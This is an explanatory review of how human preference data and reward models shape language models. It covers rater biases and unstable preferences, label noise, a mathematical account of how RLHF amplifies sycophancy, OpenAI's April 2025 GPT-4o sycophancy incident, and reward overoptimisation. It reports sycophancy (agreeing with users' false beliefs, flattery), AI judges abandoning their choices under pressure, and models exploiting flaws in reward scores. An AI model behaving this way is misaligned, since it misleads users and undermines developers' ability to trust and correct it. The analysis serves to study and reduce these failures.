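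Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar improvements. The models favoured jargon a little over 23% of the time, close to the human 20.9%, but they still favoured length 45.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% for humans. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%. The improvements may not fully carry over to other text, because GPT-4o added the features to both the training pairs and the test pairs. The models may partly have learned to recognise jargon as GPT-4o writes it.

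### When is a liking for length or lists an error?

Whether a rater's preference for a feature such as a numbered list is a bias depends on what the feature does for the reader. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, so a rater who prefers it is responding to a real benefit. In an argument about whether modern art is lazy, a list can hide how one claim supports the next, and a rater who prefers it there because it looks organised is mistaking a tidy layout for quality.

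The altered pairs suggest that most people prefer longer answers for the extra content, not the extra words. A developer who simply penalises long answers would then remove something people value. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports an example from 2025 work by Bu and colleagues. Two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also lowered their overall accuracy and more than doubled their failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

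A preference for confident tone is harder to defend as a matter of taste. The crowd workers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues were answering a question about factual errors, not about which style they enjoyed, and they got it wrong more often when the model's answer sounded authoritative. Some people may still enjoy a confident style, but a developer who wants to respect that preference should check the facts separately.

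The preference for lists is the hardest case. People favoured structure by a wide margin when the content stayed roughly the same, which looks like a real preference for the layout. But that study didn't measure whether readers understood or remembered the structured version better, and each participant judged at most three pairs. A user who reads twenty answers a day may like the first list and be tired of lists by the end of the week, which a single comparison can't measure.

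## Whether people hold stable preferences, and whether preferences track value

People's preferences can change. A reader might like lists on Monday and be tired of them by Friday. Some raters may have no preference until someone asks them to pick. Psychologists and political scientists have studied this possibility since the 1960s, mostly with questions about politics and gambling.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

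In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of Americans who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On some issues, a person's first answer was little help in predicting a later one. If people had been slowly changing their minds, their answers would have drifted further from the original as time passed. On the clearest example, though, the answers were about as similar after four years as after two. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on that issue and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Researchers now call such answers non-attitudes. (In 1975 Christopher Achen blamed the questions instead, since someone with a steady view can answer a vague question differently each time.)

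In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have the same problem. They note that people who have no opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results change sharply when "I don't know" is an option. Raters who have to pick A or B can't answer "I don't know".

Even people who care about a question can give answers that depend on how it is asked. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported what are now called preference reversals. For example, one bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and another a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people choose the safer bet when offered the pair but put a higher price on the riskier one, apparently because naming a price draws attention to the size of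 the prize. So a careful rater might rank two answers one way in a direct comparison and the other way when scoring them out of ten, and it isn't obvious which ranking is the true one.

Framing has a similar effect. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% of people preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with a one in three chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% preferred it.

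Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a rater who reads a neutral answer to a political question may think about fairness one day and evasiveness the next. Both are reasonable things to care about, so the choice isn't random, but it depends on which one the rater happens to think of.

### The same answer, scored twice

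Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds. Non-attitudes carry no information about what people value, so the researchers recommend discarding them or giving them less weight. Constructed preferences carry some information but require more careful questions. Measurement artefacts, such as a rater misreading an answer, come from faults in the task, which should be fixed. Only genuine preferences are fully suitable for training.

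They looked for these kinds in PRISM, a dataset in which people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. Some participants had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points (35 on average) and classified each by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
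|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a user's remark about leaders of insurrections | 63 and 85 |

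Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had selected the cases because the scores disagreed. As they acknowledge, the percentage therefore can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. They also classified each case partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about its content. This made it almost certain that they would classify all 18 exchanges of greetings or thanks as non-attitudes, as they did.

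Estimates of how often people are inconsistent are hard to interpret. Among 683 pairs of near-identical PRISM prompts scored by the same person, 136 pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart. In about half of those 136 pairs, the model's replies weren't identical, so the person may have liked one reply more. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold gives a rate of 55% across 43,933 pairs, and the researchers don't explain why the two rates differ so much.

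All of these are numerical scores, while most methods in earlier sections learn from pairwise choices. Someone who gives a greeting 10 on one day and 100 on another may have used the scale differently, and might still pick that greeting over a ruder one both times. Pairwise choices avoid this problem, but they can still reflect non-attitudes, since a rater with no opinion about two greetings still has to pick one.

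### Reworded requests and verdicts that flip

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person rated each request only once, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning. They found seven and judged three to be equivalent.

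On those three pairs, 71% of ratings differed by 15 points or less and 17% differed by more than 30. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters as a group may not have agreed. Their average ratings for the reactor requests were 80 and 65. The higher-rated request mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximising power output, so some people may have thought the first was worse.

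For the other four pairs, the researchers decided in advance which request was more harmful. In 8% of cases, a person rated the supposedly milder request more than 15 points higher than the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent raters changed whether most raters scored the request above 50. They defined "inconsistent" differently in this analysis. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

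The ratio doesn't account for differences in harm between requests on the same theme. Li and colleagues used a language model to write versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and chose the final 150 from across the range. Suppose one rater gives 90 to every request about children and 20 to every request about privacy. This rater's ratio is zero, which looks perfectly consistent. Another rater considers how dangerous each request is and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. The second rater's ratio is about 1, which the researchers take as a sign of weak or absent preferences, although this rater may well be reading more carefully.

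Raters with below-average ratios gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases harm judgments toward being too permissive, so it won't average out. In the data, people whose ratings depend more on the theme tend to see more harm, which could just be a difference between people. The 18.6% is also uncertain. In a more detailed analysis using samples of five raters, keeping only the more consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, which is 11.3% if all 150 requests count. By design, nearly two thirds of the requests came from the middle of the harm range, where verdicts flip most easily.

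The researchers also tested whether a rater's age, education, politics or psychological traits predicted the ratio. These explained almost nothing, so a developer couldn't use them to screen out raters with high ratios.

### Defending a choice they didn't make

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

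*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset. After some choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For each participant, four of these pages showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unreported.

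One participant chose an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed a worse response, which described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this second response as "specific and accurate".

This shows that people's explanations are poor evidence of why they chose, but we can infer much less from it about the choice itself. The participant made each choice before the swap, and ordinary preference data would have recorded it correctly. Someone with a real preference could still accept the page's claim, perhaps because they assumed they had clicked the wrong button or did not reread the text.

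The written justifications support this more cautious reading. In 69 of the 200 cases, people didn't report a swap but gave reasons that matched the response they had originally picked. The reasons matched the swapped-in response in only 42 cases and were too vague to classify in 71. Language models sorted the justifications, with manual checks. So at least some participants remembered what they had liked, even while looking at the other response.

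However, swaps can affect later choices. In earlier face experiments, people became more likely to choose the face that experimenters had wrongly presented as their choice, and in a political survey, reversing people's answers shifted how they intended to vote. A labelling website that misreported raters' choices to them could therefore create preferences as well as record them, but the people who run ordinary labelling websites have no reason to do this.

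Testing whether a preference is stable requires showing people the same pair again, which Wu leaves to future work. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test. Ten people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

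If people chose at random each time with fixed probabilities, 68% agreement would mean they picked their favourite about 80% of the time, which is a weak but real preference. Agreement was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones, but with only 46 strong and 29 slight preferences, that difference could easily be chance.

### Do AI judges know what they chose?

Replacing human raters with language models changes the form of the problem but doesn't remove it. Wu asked 15 models released in 2024 and 2025 to choose between two responses, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the response it rejected. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in between 4% and 33%.

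The models could often catch the error by rereading their earlier reasoning. When their first reply gave a choice without reasons, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every error.

Models changed their choices much more often under pressure than in response to misinformation. In another condition, Wu correctly told each model which response it had chosen, but argued that the other was much better and asked it to reconsider. The median rate of switching across 13 models was 91%. This has little to do with memory, since Wu had told the models what they chose.

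### Wrong labels that accuracy doesn't reveal

Wu's third experiment tested how unreliable labels affect a reward model. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, reversed a random share of them, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Wu then tested all the models on the same unaltered test set. The table shows results for the smaller model.

| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
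|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved when about 33% were wrong.

Random label flips shrink score gaps without reversing them, and accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. If 80% of raters prefer A and 30% of labels flip, the ideal score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.49, a loss of nearly two thirds, but the model gets the test pair right as often as before. A developer who checks only accuracy would miss this loss.

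Reversing labels changed the order of the scores as well as shrinking the gaps between them. With 30% of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with the version trained on uncorrupted labels on about 20% of test pairs. Uniform shrinkage alone would do little harm, since best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores and a lower β would make up for the smaller gaps in reinforcement learning.

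Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels reversed, the picks scored no better than random ones under the uncorrupted reward model. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses, but that is no evidence that the responses were improving, because with any scorer the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two.

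Something similar happened outside the laboratory with UltraFeedback, the AI-labelled dataset mentioned earlier. According to Wu, correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of its examples. People found the bug by reading the data months after its release.

In a further test, Wu reversed the 30% of labels on which the score gap was smallest. This did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest gap, which suggests that errors on close pairs are the most harmful. But raters who can't decide between two responses would get about half of those pairs right by chance, so the test exaggerates the effect of ordinary indecision.

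### Tired or distressed raters

Random variation in raters' choices averages out, but the effect of a mood that many raters share may not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress, mood and attention affect what raters reward. They suggest, for example, that people who read distressing material for long periods may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over those that suggest practical help.

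The proposal has no data from raters and relies mainly on evidence from content moderators, whose work is known to cause psychological strain. Its numbers are illustrative. If 20% of labels came from raters whose state made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall win rate would rise by 3 points, for instance from 50% to 53%. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't reduce this shift.

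Shared conditions would also make the data less informative than it looks. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between the judgments of people in the same group is 0.1. Together they would provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that will measure the emotional style of three versions of an open language model. It could show whether their measures are reliable, but not whether raters' moods caused any difference between the versions. Testing that directly would require checking whether individual raters' choices change as they see more distressing material, and only the companies and their contractors hold the necessary records.

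### How much instability can training tolerate?

There is a good defence of ordinary practice, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of it. They regard a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts as having a measurable weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. Random-utility models were designed for this kind of variation. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 75–25 split corresponds to a score gap of 1.1, and the model doesn't require the rater to have decided in advance.

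True non-attitudes may do even less harm, because raters who have no view and choose at random shrink the gap between two options but can't reverse their order. Suppose 60% of raters have a firm view, and four in five of them favour A, while the other 40% choose at random. A wins 68% of comparisons instead of the 80% it would win among raters with firm views.

Preferences also seem to be fairly stable in clear cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues accept as plausible for many preference-labelling tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of responses, then rated 24 of the pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. The study measured similarity rather than preference, but the result suggests that people can judge AI answers consistently when the question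 is clear.

Pooled preferences can be more stable than individual ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. Preferences estimated from two random halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of at least 0.966 out of 1. A bias shared by all raters would also appear in both halves, so high reliability doesn't rule it out.

The last part of the defence is that better statistical models could handle any remaining irregularities. For instance, a developer could give each rater a separate noise level or let some items be noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise model with extra settings isn't enough, because the four kinds of response need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no preference to recover, while a constructed preference contains information that holds only for a particular wording.

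This reply is partly right, but the data are a bigger obstacle than the model. In the coin-tossing example, A would also win 68% of comparisons if every rater had the same weak preference for it. As in the Pell Grant example, telling the two populations apart takes more than one judgment per person. If asked again, 80% of raters would repeat their choice in the coin-tossing population, compared with 56% in the population with the shared weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating about 5% of items, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling job.

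Wording effects are harder to defend, because they don't average out when every rater sees the same wording. About a hundred people rated the reactor requests, and the average ratings still differed by 15 points. If the requests really are equivalent, a developer who had collected ratings for only one of them could not have detected the wording effect.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain raters' inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks. They acknowledge that nobody knows how common these problems are in large preference datasets, or whether removing inconsistent raters produces better reward models. There is good evidence that some recorded preferences are unstable, especially on trivial or contested content, but it doesn't show that most pairwise choices are meaningless.

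### From a stable preference to something valuable

A rater could make the same choice every time, for the same reasons, and still choose the less valuable answer. Amartya Sen famously described the gap between choice and welfare in "Rational Fools" (1977), where he criticised economists who inferred people's preferences from their choices and then treated satisfying those preferences as making people better off.

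Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

The joke works because the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one. Sen calls this kind of motive commitment, which means acting on a principle even when doing so makes one worse off. He distinguishes it from sympathy, where another person's suffering makes one feel worse, so helping them also serves one's own welfare. When people act from commitment, what they choose can differ from what benefits them.

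Raters can also act from commitment. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and a rater picks frank criticism over praise. The rater might want frank criticism of their own poems, or they might prefer praise but think that an assistant ought to be honest. The comparison records the same choice in both cases. A choice made for the second reason is misleading if the developer wants to learn what users enjoy, but it may be the better evidence if the developer wants to learn how an assistant should behave.

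Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They reject the idea that preferences adequately represent human values, partly because a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. Two raters might both prefer a short, honest answer to a long, evasive one, the first because it is short and the second because it is honest. They would disagree if the choice were between a long, honest answer and a short, evasive one, but nobody could predict that from their first choices alone.

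They also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. A rater might be unable to decide between a comforting reply to a grieving person and a frank one. If the replies were exactly equal in value, correcting a typo in the comforting reply would make it better than the frank one. But the rater may remain just as torn after the correction. A preference model that gives each response a single score must either treat the original replies as equal or rank one above the other, and neither describes the rater's view.

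Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. A good tutor, for example, sometimes makes a student work through a problem when the student would rather have the answer. Training on the student's choices alone could produce a worse tutor.

### Why keep preferences as the standard?

The best argument for relying on users' preferences is that somebody has to decide what is valuable, and letting someone else decide can be worse. A developer who overrides users' choices to serve what the developer believes are their real interests may just be imposing the developer's own taste. This is especially worrying for a system with millions of users who disagree about religion, politics and how to live.

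Negotiated standards don't avoid the difficulty entirely. People bring preferences to a negotiation, and someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when they can't agree. But participants may bring more considered preferences than a rater expresses in a minute, and they can give reasons and hear objections.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person's good should be judged by their preferences, but he accepted that people's actual choices can be mistaken. He therefore used the preferences someone would have if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on envy or sadism, when deciding what is good for society.

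This version answers many of the objections. Raters who trust a confident but false medical answer lack a relevant fact, so their choice doesn't express the preference that matters. Tired raters and those who respond to a quirk of wording fail Harsanyi's conditions too. But nobody can observe these idealised preferences directly, so a developer has to estimate them from choices people made under much worse conditions.

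For some tasks, the difference between preference and value hardly matters. If a reader wants a cheerful poem about a goldfish and enjoys the one they pick, there may be no further fact about which poem was better for them. For a medical question, there usually is a fact about which answer was better, and a developer can check at least part of it. Advice and emotional support fall between the two. A user might know all the relevant facts, think carefully, and still prefer an assistant that flatters them, and under Harsanyi's standard the developer has no grounds for calling that preference a mistake.

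## How training passes on and enlarges a bias

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Such agreement makes an answer worse, even if the user likes it. Raters seem to prefer sycophantic answers only slightly, but training can turn that slight preference into a large change in behaviour. The paper works out when this happens.

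### A small gap and a large change

In the earlier example, raters picked the agreeable answer over the correct one 57.4% of the time, so the agreeable answer's fitted score was 0.30 higher. Suppose 30% of the reference policy's responses agree with the user's mistake, the other 70% correct it, and all responses within each group have the same score. The reweighting formula then multiplies the odds of an agreeing response by e^(0.30/β). The table shows the result for three policies that agree at different rates before training.

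| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 30% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 37% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 66% | 4.3% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90% | 17% | 0% |

When β is 0.1 and both the fit and the optimisation work correctly, the first policy learns to give the wrong answer nine times in ten, although raters preferred that answer in fewer than six comparisons out of ten.

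A policy that never agrees wrongly stays that way, because reweighting can't raise a probability of zero. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. But if a policy agrees wrongly even 1% of the time, strong optimisation raises that to 17%. The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas in a real network, agreement could spread to questions the policy used to get right.

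### Which behaviours become more common

Let g(y) be 1 if response y agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g is then the share of responses that agree. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes this share by

Cov( g, e^(s/β) ) / Z

Here s is the score, Z is the average of e^(s/β), and both Z and the covariance are computed over the reference policy's responses to the prompt. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it have a higher average weight, e^(s/β), than the responses that don't.

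After reweighting, the share of agreeing responses is the old average of g × e^(s/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g and putting everything over Z leaves a numerator equal to the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is the definition of covariance. The same proof works if g records something other than agreement, such as whether a response contains a list.

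For a yes-or-no behaviour, the covariance is p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of responses that agree before training, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the example with β at 0.2, the average weights are 4.48 and 1, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 3.48, or 0.73. Dividing this by Z, which is 2.04, gives an increase of 36 percentage points, from 30% to 66%. If the policy never agrees before training, p(1 − p) is zero, so the covariance is zero too.

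### Weak and strong optimisation

When β is large, e^(s/β) is close to 1 + s/β, and the change in the share of agreeing responses is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses) / β

The difference in brackets is the mean gap. When optimisation is weak enough, whether sycophancy grows on a prompt depends only on the sign of this gap. With β at 1, the approximation gives a rise in agreement from 30% to 36.3%, and the exact figure is 36.6%. With β at 0.05, it gives an impossible 156%, so it can't be used there.

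Under strong optimisation, rare responses with very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change. To adapt their case to the example, suppose that one correcting response in a hundred is so well put that it scores 1, while the others still score 0. The mean gap falls only from 0.30 to 0.29. Agreement rises to 36% with β at 1 and to 44% with β at 0.2, but falls to 4% with β at 0.1, because the rare high-scoring correction then outweighs all the other responses. A rare agreeing answer with a very high score would have the opposite effect.

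Best-of-N sampling has its own version of the covariance result. Let U(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. A response gets through if the other N − 1 samples all score no higher, which happens with probability U(y)^(N − 1), and the change in the share of agreeing responses is

N × Cov( g, U^(N − 1) )

If every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, best-of-N sampling gives the user an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N samples agrees. If 30% of responses agree, the user gets an agreeing answer 51% of the time with two samples and 83% with five. This is true however small the gap in scores is, but real scores overlap, which weakens the effect. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the means differ by 0.30, best-of-two raises agreement only from 30% to 34%.

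### From comparisons to the gap

The gap comes from mixed pairs, in which a rater compares one agreeing answer with one correcting answer. Let B be the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, taken over all the mixed pairs the reference policy would produce. If the Bradley–Terry model is true and the data are unlimited, B equals the mean gap in the learned scores. In the running example, the agreeing answer has a 57.4% chance of winning in each mixed pair, so B is 0.30.

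If the choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the link holds only approximately. Suppose all the true and predicted win rates on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the model's predictions are off by ε on average. The mean gap is then at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If win rates are between 20% and 80%, a B of 0.30 guarantees a gap in favour of agreement as long as the average error is below 4.8 percentage points. If win rates are between 5% and 95%, the error must be below 1.4 points. Shapira and colleagues also give an example with four answers and inconsistent choices in which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting scores are on average 0.07 lower for agreement.

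If raters favour whichever side of a debate the user is on, B can be positive for users on both sides, so balancing the political views in a dataset wouldn't remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone who holds a misconception will mistake agreement with it for accuracy.

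### Why winning most comparisons isn't enough

Agreeing answers can win most mixed pairs without having the higher average score, because B averages log-odds, and log-odds have no lower limit.

Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mild, such as going along with a wrong date, and beat corrections 60% of the time. The other 10% are dangerous, such as agreeing that two cleaning products are safe to mix, and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the dangerous ones, so the average is

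0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

Responses that agree win more comparisons than they lose but have the lower average score. A developer who wants to predict the difference in average scores therefore has to consider the margin of each comparison as well as which response wins.

In this example, agreement rises from 30% to 37% with β at 1 despite the negative gap, almost exactly as in the original example. Training nearly eliminates the dangerous answers, which fall from 3% of responses to 0.03%, but it makes the mild ones more common. Agreement falls overall only if β is above about 10, which is what "weak optimisation" means here. The mean gap can be misleading whenever a few answers have extreme scores.

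### Measuring the gap in open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from a sycophancy test built on general-knowledge benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but says they aren't sure. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking, "Are you sure?"

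For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses written to support the user's view had the higher average score. This rate was slightly higher for "Are you sure?" prompts. It was similar across the three reward models, so using a larger one didn't reduce it.

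On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the reward models favoured correction on average. The share of prompts on which they favoured agreement also does not show how large the gaps were. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, since a reward model with no preference would score agreement higher about half the time.

The two instructions could also have affected more than whether the model agreed with the user. A model told to support the user may sound warmer and less hesitant, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd tests of truthfulness. In one example, the user asks the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

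Next, to test whether the gap predicts behaviour, they had the reward model pick the best of N responses from a different language model and counted how often the chosen response agreed with the user's mistake. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where they had measured a gap towards agreement and fell on the others. Some connection was likely, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. But the two sets of responses came from different models, which shows that the gap wasn't peculiar to one model's writing.

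The second model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before, over the full set of prompts. This result comes from a single trained model. Most prompts had a gap towards correction, so the sign of the gap alone wouldn't have predicted the overall increase.

### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues then ask for the smallest change to training that would stop sycophancy from growing. Among all the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer would get it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every agreeing response to a prompt with a false belief:

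penalty = β × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

In the running example, m₁/m₀ is e^(0.30/β), so the penalty is 0.30 for any β. The agreeing and correcting answers then have equal scores, and agreement stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities within each group, so training can still favour a clear correction over a muddled one. It also doesn't reduce the agreement that was already there, so the policy still agrees with 30% of the mistakes.

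Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps average sycophancy from rising, though sycophancy can still rise on some prompts.

They proved these results but did not train a model with the correction. The closest evidence they cite is a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score.

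The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would also punish an assistant for confirming something true. If the detector misses one agreeing answer in five, then under strong optimisation (β = 0.1) agreement rises from 30% to 67% even with the penalty of 0.30, because training makes the missed answers more common. These would be the subtler ones, such as a reply that never endorses the user's claim but mentions only the evidence for it.

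### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two accounts within the week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal,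 "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Thumbs ratings aren't pairwise comparisons, so the results about mixed pairs don't apply to them. The covariance result does, because it holds for any score, including a weighted mix of several. Changing the weights in such a mix can reverse the direction of training. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores correction 0.5 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.8 higher than correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined score is 0.24 higher for correction, and with β at 0.1 agreement falls from 30% to 4%. If it has half the weight, the combined score is 0.15 higher for agreement, and agreement rises from 30% to 66%.

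People who press the thumbs buttons are judging replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, as calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. Its A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users like being agreed with, those measures share the bias of the training signal, and a more sycophantic model will score better on them. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy directly. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since said that problems with a model's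 behaviour can block a release even when the A/B tests look good.

The episode fits the theory but is weak evidence about the cause, because OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The two accounts also differ, with the first describing thumbs feedback as a normal part of training and the second as an addition in this update.

A later case shows a learned habit spreading. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally rewarded metaphors about mythical creatures. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of those mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. A theory that treats each prompt separately can't explain this spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came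 from* says that the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still showed the habit.

### When the score itself stops working

In the running example, the learned score matched raters' choices perfectly, so the bias came from the choices. Real reward models also make their own errors, and optimisation favours responses that score too high because of them.

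*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model writes two ordinary answers 49% of the time each, with true quality 0.9 and 0.6, and a rare third answer 2% of the time, with quality 0.4. The score is 60% true quality and 40% some irrelevant feature. If we fill in the numbers by assuming that only the rare answer has that feature, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The score looks good on the model's usual output, where its correlation with quality is about 0.8. The table shows what happens as optimisation gets stronger.

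| β | Share of the rare, bad answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.47 |

Quality first rises, because training favours the better ordinary answer over the other, and then falls as the rare answer replaces them. This is called overoptimisation, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of it. Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

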